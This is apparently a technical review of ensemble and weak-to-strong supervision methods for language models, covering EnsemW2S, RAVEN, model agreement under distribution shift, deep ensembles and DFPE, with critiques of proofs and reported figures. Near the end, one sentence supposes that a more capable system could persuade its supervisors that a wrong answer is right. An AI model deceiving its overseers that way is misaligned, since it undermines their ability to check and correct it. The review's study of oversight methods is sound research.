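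To update the token weights, EnsemW2S multiplies the weight of each missed token by exp(α) and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Suppose ten tokens each have a weight of 0.1, and a copy misses five of them. With p at 0.6, exp(α) is 1.5, so the weight of each missed token rises to 0.15. After rescaling, the five missed tokens hold 60% of the total weight. The missed tokens' share equals p for any e and p. A new copy that made the same mistakes as the last one would therefore have an error of p and fail the test in step 3, so each new member must differ from the one before it.

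### The training-error theorem

Agrawal and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why adding copies should help. If every copy has an error below p, they claim, the ensemble's training error is less than

$$Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \dots \times Z_T,$$

where T is the number of rounds and $Z_t$ is the total weight of all tokens in round t after the increases but before rescaling. They state that every $Z_t$ is below one, in which case the bound would shrink exponentially with more rounds.

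The proof assumes that tokens are independent, which is unrealistic because the first half of a word often determines the second. The theorem also evaluates each prediction given the correct preceding tokens, so it does not account for early mistakes that carry over into the rest of an answer.

The more serious problem is that $Z_t$ cannot be below one. The weights add up to one at the start of each round, and EnsemW2S raises some of them without lowering any. The proof's formula for $Z_t$ simplifies to (1 − e)/(1 − p), which is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 in the example. After five such rounds the product is 3.05, so the proof guarantees only that the error rate is below 305%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. AdaBoost avoids this problem by also lowering the weights of examples the classifier got right. EnsemW2S may still work, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

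### Results with Qwen models

In the main experiments, the weak experts were copies of Qwen2.5-3B (three billion parameters) and the student was Qwen2.5-7B (seven billion). Agrawal and colleagues used three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC (school science), Quartz (how a change in one quantity affects another) and Math-MC (mathematics).

For the in-distribution tests, EnsemW2S split each dataset at random, trained the experts on one half and had them label the other. For the easy-to-hard tests, the experts learned from the easy questions and labelled the hard ones. In a third group of tests, models trained on Math-MC answered mathematics questions from MMLU.

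The table compares a student trained on one expert's labels with a student trained on the boosted ensemble's labels. The ceiling is the accuracy of the same 7B model trained on correct answers to the questions the experts labelled. Both performance gap recovered (PGR) figures take the single expert as the supervisor. All other figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Single expert | Boosted experts | Student of single expert | Student of boosted experts | Ceiling | PGR, single → boosted |
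|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, in-distribution | 54.02 | 57.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 | 0.51 → 0.87 |
| Quartz, in-distribution | 81.25 | 85.20 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 | 0.49 → 0.91 |
| Math-MC, in-distribution | 61.74 | 64.00 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 | 0.28 → 0.79 |
| ARC, easy-to-hard | 43.00 | 45.76 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 | 0.29 → 0.45 |
| Quartz, easy-to-hard | 80.99 | 82.02 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 | 0.35 → 0.73 |
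| Math-MC, easy-to-hard | 50.16 | – | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 | 0.53 → 0.89 |
| MMLU elementary | 71.43 | 73.28 | 73.91 | 76.19 | 75.66 | 0.59 → 1.13 |
| MMLU high school | 50.00 | 53.00 | 52.59 | 53.70 | 54.00 | 0.65 → 0.93 |
| MMLU college | 33.00 | 37.00 | 46.00 | 47.00 | 47.50 | 0.90 → 0.97 |

Boosting the experts improved the student in every test, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The in-distribution PGR figures look more impressive because the gaps are small. On Quartz, a gain of 3.15 points raised PGR from 0.49 to 0.91. On hard ARC questions, where the ceiling was further away, PGR rose only from 0.29 to 0.45, and the student scored just 0.9 points above the boosted experts that taught it.

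The published figures for hard Math-MC questions contain two apparent mistakes. The main results give the experts' accuracies as 33% and 37%, the same as for college mathematics, but an appendix gives 50.16% for the single expert. The table uses the appendix figure. Agrawal and colleagues also report that the student gained 1.17 points, but that is its remaining distance from the ceiling. The student gained 3.88 points, the largest gain in the table.

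The gains on MMLU amount to only a few questions. The test set has 270 questions in high-school mathematics and 100 in college mathematics, so the students' gains of 1.11 and 1.00 points equal three questions and one question, respectively. On elementary mathematics, the student beat the ceiling by two questions out of 378. The Qwen results have no standard errors.

Another baseline is a 7B model trained only on the correct answers used to train the experts. It scored 56.04% on ARC in-distribution and 45.42% on hard ARC questions. Adding a single expert's labels raised the in-distribution score by 0.7 points and left the hard score unchanged, while adding the boosted experts' labels raised them by 2.7 and 1.3 points. On hard Math-MC questions, the 7B model scored 49.00%, which rose to 55.86% with a single expert's labels and 59.74% with the boosted experts' labels. Weak labels can therefore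 add a lot to correct ones, but a single expert's labels added little on two of the three datasets.

### How much came from boosting

The boosted experts beat the single expert by 1.0 to 4.0 points in the tests with reliable figures. To check whether the gain came only from having more models, Agrawal and colleagues combined five experts with equal weights. On in-distribution Quartz questions, this ensemble scored 76.02%, the single expert 81.25% and EnsemW2S 85.20%. On ARC, their scores were 52.75%, 54.02% and 57.04%, respectively.

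These results suggest that the members' weights matter, but the equal-weight ensemble always had five members, whereas EnsemW2S used validation questions to decide how many to keep. Stopping after two or three rounds may explain part of the difference, particularly if later copies were poor. Agrawal and colleagues call the equal-weight ensemble similar to bagging, but they apparently kept the boosted copies. Copies trained on ordinary random samples would be a fairer test of boosting, because they might also beat a single expert.

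In EnsemW2S, averaging the models' raw scores instead of their probabilities did not help. Weighting tokens in groups of up to 16 made little difference, but weighting whole answers worked less well than weighting single tokens.

### Repeated runs with smaller models

Agrawal and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and averaged three runs per pair. The students in these pairs learned only from the experts' labels, as in the original study by Burns and colleagues.

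On in-distribution Quartz questions, boosting the experts improved all 15 students, by 1.4 points on average. On hard questions it improved 13 of them, and the average change across all 15 was a gain of 0.8 points. This consistency is encouraging, although the results are not independent because the pairs of weak and strong models overlap. However, many of these models could not do the task. On hard Quartz questions, nine of the 15 students scored below 50% before boosting, which is what guessing would give with two options. On hard ARC questions, which usually have four options, every student scored below 25% with or without boosting.

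Scores below chance probably result from how the researchers defined difficulty. For ARC and Quartz, they counted a question as hard if Pythia-160m tended to get it wrong, and other Pythia models probably choose the same wrong options. These questions are not necessarily hard for models outside the Pythia family. Qwen2.5-3B scored almost the same on hard Quartz questions (80.99%) as on a random sample (81.25%).

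Without correct answers in their training data, the students also recovered little of the gap. When Pythia-1.4b taught Pythia-2.8b on in-distribution questions, the teacher scored 69.64% and the student 67.94%, while a student taught by the boosted experts scored 68.92%. Both students did worse than the single teacher, so PGR was negative. On hard questions, the same pair had a PGR of 0.21 without boosting and 0.25 with it. The correct answers that students also received in the Qwen experiments may therefore explain much of the far higher PGR there.

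The most surprising result came from the six pairs whose experts had at least 410 million parameters and scored above chance on hard Quartz questions. Boosting made the labels less accurate in all six, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, yet five of the six students improved. The boosted experts did predict more individual tokens correctly, which may have helped the students. The improvements could also be noise, since most were about one point or less.

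### Other ways to use several weak supervisors

An earlier test of boosting had failed. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined small GPT-2 models that judged whether answers to science questions from the SciQ dataset were correct. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They tried bagging, AdaBoost and gradient boosting, which trains each new model to reduce the error that the earlier ones leave.

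| Weak teachers | Teacher's accuracy | GPT-2 medium as student | GPT-2 large as student | GPT-2 XL as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 small models, bagging | 66.1 → 68.9 | 65.9 → 67.8 | 67.6 → 68.8 | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| 7 medium models, bagging | 69.4 → 71.4 | – | 71.7 → 72.7 | 73.0 → 73.8 |
| 3 small models, AdaBoost | 68.5 → 68.6 | 67.2 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 67.5 | 68.5 → 67.6 |
| 3 small models, gradient boosting | 68.5 → 69.5 | 67.2 → 67.2 | 68.0 → 68.8 | 68.5 → 67.9 |

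Bagging improved the scores of four of the five students, while all three students in the AdaBoost runs scored about the same or slightly worse. With 2,000 test items, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the smaller changes may be noise.

The first AdaBoost model was 68.5% accurate on its own, the second 63.8% and the third 52.0%. Sang and colleagues found that the later models barely reduced their training loss. These models were trained mostly on the hardest examples, which were not typical of the dataset, and failed to learn the task. They differed from the first model mainly in being less accurate, which is the kind of false diversity that Kim warned of.

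Agrawal and colleagues ran AdaBoost on the same dataset, also mostly with GPT-2 models, and got the opposite result. They report average improvements of 6.5% on a random split and 3% on a split from easy to hard questions. The student beat its ceiling in one random-split pair, but the smallest and largest pairs did not improve on the easy-to-hard split. The disagreement between the two studies, which neither explains, suggests that the success of boosting language models depends heavily on training details.

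Sang and colleagues also tried combining repeated runs of one teacher, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. Giving it background information written by a larger model raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 74.9%, and a vote over 11 such runs raised it to 76.8%. But the student's accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.1%. The researchers attribute this small gain to the similarity of the runs and suggest using models of comparable size with different architectures.

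Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Liu and Alahi, *Co-Supervised Learning*, that replaces one general supervisor with a hierarchy of specialists. This resembles a panel of human experts from different fields more closely than EnsemW2S does. The EnsemW2S experts are copies of one model trained on the same questions, so they are likely to share any gaps left by its pre-training.

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a single teacher and estimates which of the teacher's labels to trust before training the student. It criticises training methods such as ensemble supervision because they often require several teachers, repeated queries or complicated pipelines. Such a filter could also screen an ensemble's labels.

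### When a less accurate supervisor teaches better

All the ensembles above are designed to make the teacher more accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that this can be the wrong target because a student does not copy every mistake. Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can learn only straight lines. One supervisor's labels scatter widely around the true line, and another's follow a line with a slightly wrong slope. The first supervisor has the larger error, but with enough data the scatter averages out and the student finds the true line. The second supervisor's student learns the same wrong slope as its supervisor.

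Under squared error, for a student that finds the best fit within a fixed set of functions, they prove that

$$\text{supervisor's error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + I,$$

where I is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce, F is the part it filters out, and A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. If A is 1, a supervisor with I = 1 and F = 4 has an error of 5 and produces a student with an error of 2. A supervisor with I = 3 and F = 0 has an error of only 3 but produces a student with an error of 4.

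The same holds for an ensemble. Weights based on the supervisors' own errors, such as those in EnsemW2S, can almost exclude a supervisor whose errors the student would have filtered out. Li and Cai show that the resulting student can be much worse than the best possible one. The right weights cannot be determined from any number of unlabelled questions, because the same supervisor answers can be consistent with two different sets of correct answers that require different weights. Some labelled questions are needed, but perhaps not many. With m supervisors and n labelled questions, the expected extra error from choosing the weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n.

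This could explain why less accurate labels sometimes produced better students in the Pythia experiments, but the theory does not strictly apply there. It assumes that the student's predictions depend linearly on its labels, which is not true of fine-tuning a whole language model. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data and leave open how often accuracy and teaching value diverge in practice. Their argument is still a reason to judge supervisors by the students they produce. EnsemW2S sets its weights by the experts' errors on the labelled questions and does not adjust them while the student learns, whereas RAVEN, a method designed for distribution shifts, adjusts its weights during the student's training.

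### Training a model to make varied mistakes

*D-FUSEr*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also uses training to shape the errors a model makes, but its purpose is to improve votes over repeated answers from that model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts. If the other attempts all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote with 60%. If the other attempts are spread evenly over three wrong answers, each gets 20% and the correct answer wins with the same 40%.

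The method therefore adds a training reward for wrong answers that differ from each other. *D-FUSEr* proves that models with a higher reward have higher expected accuracy under voting. The benefit depends on a plurality rule, since a strict majority vote treats all wrong answers alike.

A second technique prompts the model to name the most common mistake alongside its own answer. The combiner can then subtract these "anti-votes" from the named answer's votes. Suppose 45 of 100 attempts give one wrong answer, 40 give the correct one and the rest are scattered. If 20 attempts name the leading answer as a likely mistake, its total falls to 25 and the correct answer wins with 40. But if the model often mistakes the correct answer for an error, anti-votes can make the result worse, so the guarantee in *D-FUSEr* holds only under certain conditions.

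*D-FUSEr* reports substantial gains from both techniques across three model families and four benchmarks, without reducing single-attempt accuracy. EnsemW2S trains later members to get right what earlier ones got wrong, so it needs copies that can learn the difficult tokens, whereas a model trained with *D-FUSEr* only has to avoid repeating its most common mistake. Varied mistakes might also make a model a better teacher, because scattered errors may be harder for a student to imitate than systematic ones, but this is speculation.

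### Small models as stand-ins for people

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that small models are only an analogy for human supervisors, since nobody can yet test how well a person supervises a superhuman model. Weak-to-strong experiments still let researchers easily compare training methods, because they know the correct answers and can check what the student learned.

The results depend on what the student already knows. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.73% on Math-MC. Training on the labelled half of the dataset raised this to 62.90%. The model probably already had much of the necessary mathematical ability from pre-training, and learned from those examples how to apply it to this kind of question.

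In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) assume that the student has already acquired a hard, general skill in pre-training and that the weak teacher supplies an easier, specialised one. Weak supervision can then work because each model has a skill the other lacks. Success under these conditions does not show that weak supervisors can teach an ability the student has yet to acquire.

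Multiple-choice questions also make supervision easier, because the experts only have to recognise the correct answer among the options. A person checking a new proof or a long computer program has no such list. The student in these tests also cannot influence its supervisors, whereas a more capable system could persuade them that a wrong answer is right. EnsemW2S covers only training on example answers. Agrawal and colleagues leave the training of reward models, which score a system's outputs, to future work.

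The gap in ability between supervisor and student may matter most. 3B and 7B models from the same family are close in ability, and on most of the Qwen tests the single expert was only four to eight points below the ceiling. In Sang and colleagues' experiments, bagging the small teachers improved the medium student by 1.9 points, the large one by 1.2 and the XL one not at all. If this pattern holds for wider gaps, better weak supervisors would help least with the strongest systems, which are the hardest for people to check.

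## Ensembles under distribution shift: RAVEN and related tests

Agrawal and colleagues' boosted experts also produced better students on harder questions and on mathematics from another dataset. But fixed weights like theirs become riskier as the new data differ more from the labelled questions, because a supervisor that was reliable on those questions may mislead the student on the new data.

### Learning which supervisors to trust

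When weak supervisors learn from one kind of data and then label another kind for a strong student, the student can end up less accurate than the supervisors, which defeats the purpose of weak-to-strong training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon et al., 2025) presents RAVEN, a method that addresses this problem.

Suppose the supervisors learned to recognise cows from photographs taken in fields and rely partly on the grass. When they label photographs from other places, they get 60% right. Their mistakes follow a simple rule, that grass means cow, and a capable student can learn this rule as easily as the correct one. If the student reproduces 90% of the labels, whether they are right or wrong, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, slightly below its supervisors' 60%. Scattered mistakes would do less harm, as in Li and Cai's example.

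RAVEN trains a student on labels from several weak models, called supervisors, and learns how much weight to give each one during that training. In a simple version, each training label is a weighted average of the supervisors' labels, and training adjusts both the weights and the student to reduce the gap between the student's prediction and that average. If the student's earlier training leads it to give "cow" a probability of 90%, and supervisor A's label is "cow" while B's is "horse", moving weight from B to A reduces the gap. Over many examples, the weight moves towards supervisors whose labels fit the predictions the student already makes.

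This feedback can also go wrong if most supervisors share a mistake, because the student may learn it early and the weights then move towards the supervisors that made it. Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled questions cannot determine the right weights applies to a simpler kind of student, but it points to the same difficulty. Without correct answers for the new data, a method has to rely on things such as the student's pre-training or the assumption that most supervisors are right. Jeon and colleagues applied RAVEN to images, text and preference data, which record people's choices between two responses.

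Weighting already trained language models without correct answers is also hard. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) combined the predictions of several language models on out-of-distribution text. One set of weights depended on how spread out each model's probabilities were, and another on how far they were from the ensemble's average. Neither worked better than equal weights. According to the study, this is probably because a model that differs from the rest may be the only one that is right or the only one that is wrong, and these measures don't distinguish between the two cases.

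### Three ways a shift can undo an ensemble

On new data, the members can change rank in accuracy, their errors can become more correlated, and a combiner or pruned set chosen on the old data can become a poor choice.

In Ali's experiments, the ranking of models clearly changed between tasks. With a vote over 24 answers per question, Gemma-4-31B was the best of ten models on SuperGPQA at 69.0%, and Qwen3.6-27B was second at 67.9%. On the digital forensics tasks, Qwen scored 31.1% and Gemma 22.4%. DiffusionGemma-26B, fifth on SuperGPQA, got no forensic questions right.

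The best weights for Gemma and Qwen changed as well. On SuperGPQA, equal weights raised accuracy from 69.0% to 70.8%. On GPQA Diamond, where Gemma was again ahead, giving Qwen any weight lowered accuracy. On the forensic tasks, equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and giving Gemma four times Qwen's weight lowered it by 8.7 points, which left the pair no better than Gemma alone. A user who gave Gemma 60% of the vote because it led on SuperGPQA would be between those two settings. The best weights gave Gemma between a twelfth and a sixth of Qwen's weight, enough only to break ties. They raised accuracy by 1.5 points, a gain that came from two questions.

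The overlap between paired models' errors also changed. Ali's adjusted correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 on SuperGPQA and from 0.26 to 1.00 on the forensic tasks. At 1.00, the weaker model could correct none of the stronger one's errors. The models in some other forensic pairs complemented each other better than those in any SuperGPQA pair. Part of this wider range is probably noise, since there were only 98 forensic questions and the models got few right. Still, a user could not have relied on the overlap measured on SuperGPQA. For 35 of the 45 forensic pairs, no weight that Ali tried produced a gain.

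A trained combiner depends more on its training questions than a plain vote does. It may have learned to follow model C whenever A and B disagree, because C was usually right in such cases on the training questions. In another subject, the same rule could systematically pick wrong answers. Pruning has a similar weakness, because a model removed for adding nothing on the old questions is no longer available if it would help on new ones.

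*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested four models trained to score solutions to mathematics problems. For each problem, every model picked one of the same twelve answers from Qwen3-235B. On MATH-500, the best of the four, AceMath-72B, picked a correct answer for 95.6% of problems, while a simple vote over the twelve answers scored 95.2%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, AceMath scored 30.3% and the vote 33.3%. The other three models also did worse than the vote on science, by 1.0 to 6.5 points, but they had done worse on mathematics too, by 0.6 to 2.4 points, so the change of subject explains only part of their deficit. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so AceMath's three-point deficit amounts to six questions.

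### When agreement stops being a sign of correctness

People often accept an answer when several models agree on it and look more closely when the models disagree. A distribution shift can make agreement an unreliable guide to correctness even when voting still improves accuracy.

Suppose three independent members are each right on 80% of questions, and that those who are wrong on a question all choose the same wrong answer. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and 98.5% of their unanimous answers are right.

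Now suppose that all three members give the same wrong answer on 20% of new questions and do as well as before on the rest. The vote is right on 0.8 × 89.6% = 71.7% of the new questions. All three members are right on 0.8 × 51.2% = 41.0%, and all three are wrong on 0.8 × 0.8% + 20% = 20.6%.

| | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one member | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 89.6% | 71.7% |
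| Questions with a unanimous answer | 52.0% | 61.6% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 98.5% | 66.5% |
| Two-to-one votes that are right | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The vote still beats a single member by 7.7 points, compared with 9.6 on the original questions. But a third of the unanimous answers are now wrong, and the members are unanimous more often than before. Split votes are now more reliable than unanimous ones, so a user who checks only the split votes skips the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

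Lower accuracy alone would not have this effect. If the members were 64% accurate and their errors stayed independent, the vote would be 70.5% accurate, slightly less than in the example, and 84.9% of unanimous answers would be right. The rise in the correlation between the members' errors, from 0 to 0.44, barely affects the vote's accuracy but makes their agreement misleading.

Liu measured agreement among Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the ensemble's answer.

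| Benchmark | Accuracy of the vote | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are right | All four agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9% | about 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | about 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The approximate figures follow from the last two columns. A user who learned on MATH-500 to trust unanimous answers would accept a wrong answer about a quarter of the time on GPQA Diamond and more often on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared mistakes on GPQA Diamond came from habits that all four models had, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit. Questions that trigger these habits work like the misleading ones in the example.

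The size of the drop is doubtful, however, because the scores on the two harder benchmarks are strangely low. In Ali's experiments, Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-235B, got 86.0% of GPQA Diamond right with one answer per question, while Liu's vote of four models got 36.9%. Short output limits, unreadable answers or grading errors may have lowered Liu's scores, and some unanimous answers marked wrong may have been right. The comparison is also between results on different benchmarks, and does not test an ensemble chosen on one benchmark and then used on another.

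Liu also derives a formula for the share of questions on which all M models agree on a wrong answer:

$$\text{shared-error floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all pick that answer. No rule based on agreement alone can detect these errors.

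Across seven benchmarks, Liu's predictions of the floor were off by 0.9 percentage points on average, and related predictions of the vote's accuracy by 2.8 points. The largest miss was on AIME 2025, where the predicted accuracy was 53.1% and the actual was 43.3%. Like the Gaussian copula, the formula can miss a block of questions that mislead every model. In the worked example after the shift, a is 0.64, ρ is 0.44 and s is 1, so the formula gives a floor of 17.5% instead of the true 20.6%. Measuring a, ρ and s also requires correct answers, so users cannot detect a shift with the formula until someone has labelled some of the new questions.

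Agreement among models also helps predict whether a program is correct. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Programs on which all the models agreed passed further tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the models were split.

A signal that takes less computation comes from having a second model read the first model's answer once and measuring how far its own predictions depart from it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that this works for models of the same size from different families. In one case, however, when Qwen checked Mistral's answers to TriviaQA questions, the AUC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to look more trustworthy than right ones. Qwen was only one percentage point more accurate than Mistral on these questions, and the study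 suggests that the signal weakens as the checking model's advantage shrinks. A distribution shift that changes which model is more accurate could therefore make the signal misleading.

### Ensembles chosen on one dataset and scored on another

Few researchers have chosen an ensemble of language models on one dataset and scored it on another. Komiyama and colleagues come closest, setting vote weights on AIME 2024 and applying them unchanged to AIME 2025. Of the 165 possible trios of their 11 models, 106 (64.2%) did at least as well as their strongest member.

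The 106 trios include ties, which are likely on a test of only 30 problems. The weights could also fall almost entirely on one model, in which case the "ensemble" would match its strongest member without combining anything. Komiyama and colleagues do not report how many trios beat their strongest member. Their baseline is strict, though, because a user would have to choose the strongest member in advance, as in Kim's test on held-out questions. But the shift was mild, since both sets of problems come from the same competition one year apart.

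In a separate test, the researchers learned weights from a few AIME 2025 problems and scored the weighted ensemble on the whole competition. With five training problems, it came close to the accuracy of the best single model, which solves one problem fewer than the ensemble with the best possible weights. A few labelled questions from the new data may therefore be enough to avoid a large loss, but not to get the ensemble's full benefit. The measured accuracy is also slightly inflated, because the scored problems included the ones used for training.

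Ali tested chosen weights on new questions only within SuperGPQA. Weights chosen for each pair on 40% of the questions gave an average gain of 0.51 points on the other 60%, while equal weights gave an average loss of 0.77 points. Ali also applied the gain formula to GPQA Diamond, keeping the two rates set on SuperGPQA. Its typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 for predicting no gain or loss for any pair.

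The largest transfer test, in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), combined several signals about one model's answer instead of answers from several models. The signals included the consistency of repeated answers, token probabilities and the model's own judgement of its answer. A classifier trained on labelled examples combined them into one estimate of whether the answer was right.

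The researchers trained this classifier on one dataset and tested it on a similar one. They used pairs of datasets of mathematics problems, factual questions and programming problems, and a fourth pair of long answers about rivers and about mushrooms. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the classifier beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings. When they came from different datasets, it did so in 23 of 28, and in 13 of the 28 it was as good as a classifier trained on the new dataset. As few as 100 labelled answers could be enough for a gain.

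These results are encouraging for trained combiners, although the gains could be small. On programming problems, the combination raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 even without a shift. Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single signal by its test score, which makes the baseline harder to beat, but they also reported the best of four kinds of classifier, which favours the combination. They did not test shifts from one kind of task to another, such as from mathematics to programming.

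*AssayBench* (2026) tests language models on a more specialised task, predicting lists of genes for laboratory screens. The training and test data differ so much that the researchers found it hard to train a model that beat frontier models that had no extra training. They also built an ensemble of these frontier models, which combined their ranked lists by giving a gene more points the higher it stood on each list. An optimisation program set the models' weights and added bonuses for agreement, and the researchers kept the version that did best on validation data. They report that its performance carried over reliably to the test set. But the optimiser could also use results from similar screens in the training data, so some of the ensemble's performance may come from that information.

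### The earlier debate about image classifiers

Researchers had studied the same question with image classifiers. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of one network, each trained on the same data from different random starting values. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this method partly to get better estimates of uncertainty. A network's predictions should be less confident on data very different from its training data, and researchers hoped that averaging several networks would help.

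In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles and other methods on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five levels of strength. Every method became less accurate as the distortion increased, but ensembles of ten networks remained the most accurate. At stronger distortions, the ensembles' confidence also matched their accuracy better than the other methods' did. Five networks provided most of the benefit.

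A simpler method, temperature scaling, adjusts a network's confidence to fit a set of validation images. It worked well on similar images, but it too did much less well on heavily distorted ones.

Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble did better just because it was larger. They doubled the number of filters (the units that detect patterns in an image) in a single network. At medium and high levels of distortion, the wider network was no better than the original.

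*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) disputes the idea that ensembles have a special advantage under shift. For single networks, accuracy on the original images closely predicts accuracy on new images. Suppose networks that score 90% on the original images score 80% on new ones, and networks that score 95% score 87%. An ensemble of the 90% networks might score 95% on the original images and 87% on the new ones. On the new images, that is seven points better than its members but no better than a single 95% network. The ensemble would have to score above 87% there to show what Abe and colleagues call effective robustness.

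They compared ensembles of four networks with 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 78 trained on the larger ImageNet collection. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks, as did mixed ensembles, whose members had different designs but similar accuracy. In one comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had the same squared error in their predicted probabilities, 0.084 on the original images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. Ensembling and widening also tended to help on the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones.

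This does not necessarily contradict the test with doubled filters. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that were equally good on the original images, and doubling the filters may not have made a single network as good as the ensemble on those images. They agree that an ensemble usually beats its own members under shift, and they note that training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult.

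Disagreement among the members also added little information about unfamiliar images. It rose on new images, but so did each network's uncertainty about its own answer. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the members disagreed about as much on the original images as on the new ones. They concluded that, contrary to a Bayesian reading of ensembles, the members are not true samples from the range of networks that the training data support. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) later defended a Bayesian reading, but that dispute is about how to interpret the averaging, not how accurate it is.

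Abe and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other kinds of ensembles. Even their mixed ensembles contained only networks trained on the same images. Language models from different companies learn from partly different data, so ensembles of them might have an advantage under shift that the image classifiers lacked. Ali has released every vote from the ten models on all three datasets. Researchers could use these votes to check whether pairs of language models do better on a new dataset than single models that were equally accurate on the old one.

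## Ensembles in medicine, finance and other specialised fields

Models rank differently from field to field, so one option is to build a separate ensemble for each subject. Cohen, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *DFPE* with ten open models of up to nine billion parameters.

### A separate ensemble for each subject

DFPE, short for Diverse Fingerprint Ensemble, needs some questions with known answers from every subject but trains no model. For each subject, it takes four steps:

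1. Collect each model's responses to the labelled questions and convert every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average of a model's embeddings is its "fingerprint".
2. Group models with similar fingerprints.
3. Drop the models that are least accurate in the subject, using a quantile of the pool's accuracies as the cut-off. From each group, keep only the most accurate model that is left.
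4. Take a weighted vote of the remaining models. A model with accuracy a in the subject gets a weight of exp(5a).

With these weights, an 80% model gets 54.6 and a 60% model gets 20.1, so three 60% models that agree can outvote the 80% model, but two cannot.

AGIEval, one of the three benchmarks, consists of questions from exams such as Chinese and American college admission tests.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote | Vote weighted by overall accuracy | DFPE | DFPE's gain over the best model |
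|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 54.3% | 55.7% | 58.2% | 71.4% | +17.1 points |
| AGIEval | 50.2% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 54.6% | +4.4 points |
| MMLU | 70.8% | 72.4% | 73.1% | 73.5% | +2.7 points |

The single-model baseline is strict because it is the model that scores highest on the test questions themselves. On MMLU, however, an ordinary weighted vote gains 2.3 points over this baseline, and DFPE adds only 0.4 more.

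The gain on MMLU-Pro is surprisingly large, since Kim and Chen both found that most voting ensembles scored below their best member on this benchmark. Cohen and colleagues suggest that diversity matters more on hard questions, where single models often fail. But the best model scored even lower on AGIEval, where the gain was only 4.4 points. In its most accurate setting, DFPE kept an average of nine of the ten models per subject. Dropping one model and reweighting the others would not normally add 13 points to a weighted vote, so this result needs independent replication.

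It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from combining models. Suppose model A scores 80% in physics and 60% in law, while model B scores 60% in physics and 80% in law. Each averages 70%, but using A for physics and B for law scores 80% without any vote. DFPE is given the subject of each question, so the natural baseline is to use the one model that did best on that subject's labelled questions. Cohen and colleagues do not test this baseline, though they do compare DFPE with one router, SelectLLM, which scored 71.9% on MMLU. They also publish no accuracies by subject, so their results do not show whether medicine or law gained more than other fields.

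DFPE's grouping step, which is meant to remove near-duplicate models, seems to do little. In the most accurate setting, the cut-off removes at most the weakest of the ten models, leaving at least nine, so grouping removed hardly any. Yet leaving grouping out reportedly lowered accuracy on MMLU from 73.5% to 72.4%, more than leaving out any other step. Another setting used less computation, keeping six models on average and scoring 72.5%. The two models it selected together most often were both from the Qwen family, and grouping should have separated them more often.

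One reason may be that averaging discards the information that matters for voting. If model X answers "A" and then "B" to two questions, and model Y answers "B" and then "A", they disagree on both questions but have identical fingerprints.

The subject accuracies are also imprecise. MMLU has 1,540 labelled validation questions for 57 subjects, or about 27 each. An accuracy of 70% measured on 27 questions has a standard error of nine points, so the model with the highest measured accuracy in a subject is often not the best one.

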